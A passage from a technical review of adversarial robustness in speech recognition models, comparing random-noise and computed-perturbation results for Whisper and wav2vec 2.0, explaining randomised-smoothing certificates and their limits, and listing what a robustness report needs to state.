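| 0 | 5.3% | – | 3.9% | – |
| 0.001 | 5.2% | 38.5% | 3.9% | 10.1% |
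| 0.005 | 5.5% | 76.8% | 4.0% | 17.4% |
| 0.02 | 6.1% | 95.5% | 5.2% | 34.1% |

Random noise with a limit of 0.02 did far less damage to Whisper than a computed perturbation with a limit of 0.001. A recogniser can therefore be nearly unaffected by noise and still fail under a much quieter attack. Similarly, Pizzi and colleagues' wav2vec 2.0 models made the fewest errors in noise, but the attack almost always succeeded against them.

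Wav2vec 2.0 looks much more robust than Whisper in the table, possibly only because the attack was weaker on it. If the speech has the same crest factor as the earlier example, a limit of 0.01 corresponds to an SNR of at least 23.5 dB. At that limit, the WER of wav2vec 2.0 was 23%. Olivier and Raj had reached WERs of 80% to 84% on similar models at 25 dB, using perturbations computed on a different model. An attack with full access to the model should do at least as well as one transferred from another model.

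Resistance to random noise and resistance to attack are still related. Training on noisy speech made some recognisers harder to attack, as in the 2021 smoothing study. If a model performs well enough in random noise, it also provably resists every perturbation up to a certain size, although that size is much smaller than the noise.

### What a proven lower bound would add

An attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that works, while a certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no perturbation below a certain size changes the output. If one model's lower bound is above another's upper bound for the same recording, perturbation measure and kind of error, the first model must be more robust in that case. With only upper bounds for both models, this conclusion would depend on assuming that the attack on the first model came close to the minimum.

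The main method for large networks is randomised smoothing. Suppose a classifier gives the same answer for a share p of noisy copies of a recording, where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. A perturbation δ shifts the centre of the noise. For Gaussian noise, a shift of length ‖δ‖ can't lower the share below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The answer keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which is true for every perturbation with a Euclidean norm below

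R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

The tester can't measure p exactly, so they estimate a lower limit from a sample. If the model gives the same answer for all 10,000 noisy copies, the tester can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.9993, which gives R = 3.2σ. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time these runs take the method's main weakness.

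Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, computed such certificates for a model that sorts one-second clips into 12 spoken-keyword classes. With the loudest noise they tried, the model was correct and had a certificate for 92% of clips, and the median certificate covered perturbations with an SNR of 66 dB or higher. The median R was exactly 3.2σ at every noise level, so the number of samples limited it. The noise was also faint, with even the loudest 34 dB below the speech, assuming the speech had an RMS level of 1, as the published SNRs imply.

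Transcripts are harder, because noisy copies rarely agree on every word. The 2021 smoothing paper instead tests whether the WER between each noisy transcript and a reference sentence is below a threshold k. If a share p of noisy copies pass, the same formula gives a radius within which more than half will still pass. This guarantee is limited, because it covers single noisy transcripts rather than the result of the vote, and up to half of those transcripts could still miss the threshold.

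Olivier and Raj proved the result but never computed a certificate, because tens of thousands of runs per sentence took too long on their hardware. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) overstate that work in *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing* when they describe it as having certified transcripts. Nobody seems to have published a certified radius for full transcription.

Computing time may no longer be the main obstacle for small models. The evolutionary attack on Whisper tiny described earlier made 7,039 queries in 362 seconds. At that rate, 10,000 noisy runs would take less than nine minutes per recording.

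The certificates would be small, however. For ten seconds of speech at the same level as the earlier one-second example, noise with σ = 0.01 has an SNR of 13 dB. Even if all 10,000 noisy transcripts stayed within the threshold, R would be 0.032, which corresponds to an SNR of 55 dB. The noise has a typical norm of σ × √160,000, or 400σ, while the certificate reaches only 3.2σ. This gap widens with the length of the recording. For the fine-tuned model with this level of noise, an untargeted attack at 25 dB caused a WER of 59%. If the threshold were 50%, the true minimum for a typical recording could therefore be anywhere between about 25 and 55 dB.

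The certificate that Shamsaie and Modarressi computed for a spoken dialogue model has a similar gap. It covers the model's choice among a finite set of response types, not a transcript, and holds only for perturbations at least about 26 dB below the masking threshold. The attacks in their tests went up to the threshold. Their training method cut the success rate of attacks that force a chosen response from 91.7% to 8.3%, but the 8.3% is for the version they would deploy, which runs without smoothing and has no certificate.

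Other proof methods track the range of possible values through every layer of the network. These methods need too much time and memory to be feasible for complex models or inputs with many dimensions, according to Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) in *Position*.

Cullen and colleagues point out that a certificate gives the distance to the nearest change in output but doesn't show that the output is correct. Even an adversarial example can have a certificate, and a recogniser that always returned an empty transcript would have an unlimited certified radius but be useless. Cullen and colleagues also warn that attackers who can see the certificates can use them to guide a search for adversarial examples.

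### What a report of robustness has to state

Athalye and colleagues ask for specific claims that others can test, such as an accuracy figure together with the size limit and the attacker's access. For speech recognisers, readers need the following information:

- **The attacker.** The report should list what the attacker knows, including the defence and the distribution of any random choices, and whether the audio passes through a loudspeaker.
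- **The goal and the measure.** Readers need the exact definition of success, the formula for size, and the WER on the same recordings without an attack.
- **The smallest result for each recording.** If one attack succeeds on half of the recordings and another on the other half, each alone suggests 50% robustness, but together they show none.
- **Steps with no useful gradient.** For every such step, the tester should name the approximation and show that the attack made progress on its own loss. For random steps, the number of draws also matters.
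- **Signs that the search had finished.** Useful checks include doubling the iterations, trying another loss, and confirming that the attack always succeeds with a very loose limit.
- **Failures.** An average over successful attacks alone makes a model look weaker than it is, and counting a failed search as proof of safety makes it look stronger.
- **Cost as a separate figure.** The total should include random draws, tuning and failed runs, and it should not stand in for size.
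- **The scope of any certificate.** Park and colleagues recommend stating where the tester adds the noise, how the software scales the recording, and what happens to the audio afterwards. In their tests, clipping the noisy audio cut the share of keyword clips with a correct, certified answer from 92% to 80%. A certificate for frequency features doesn't carry over to the waveform.
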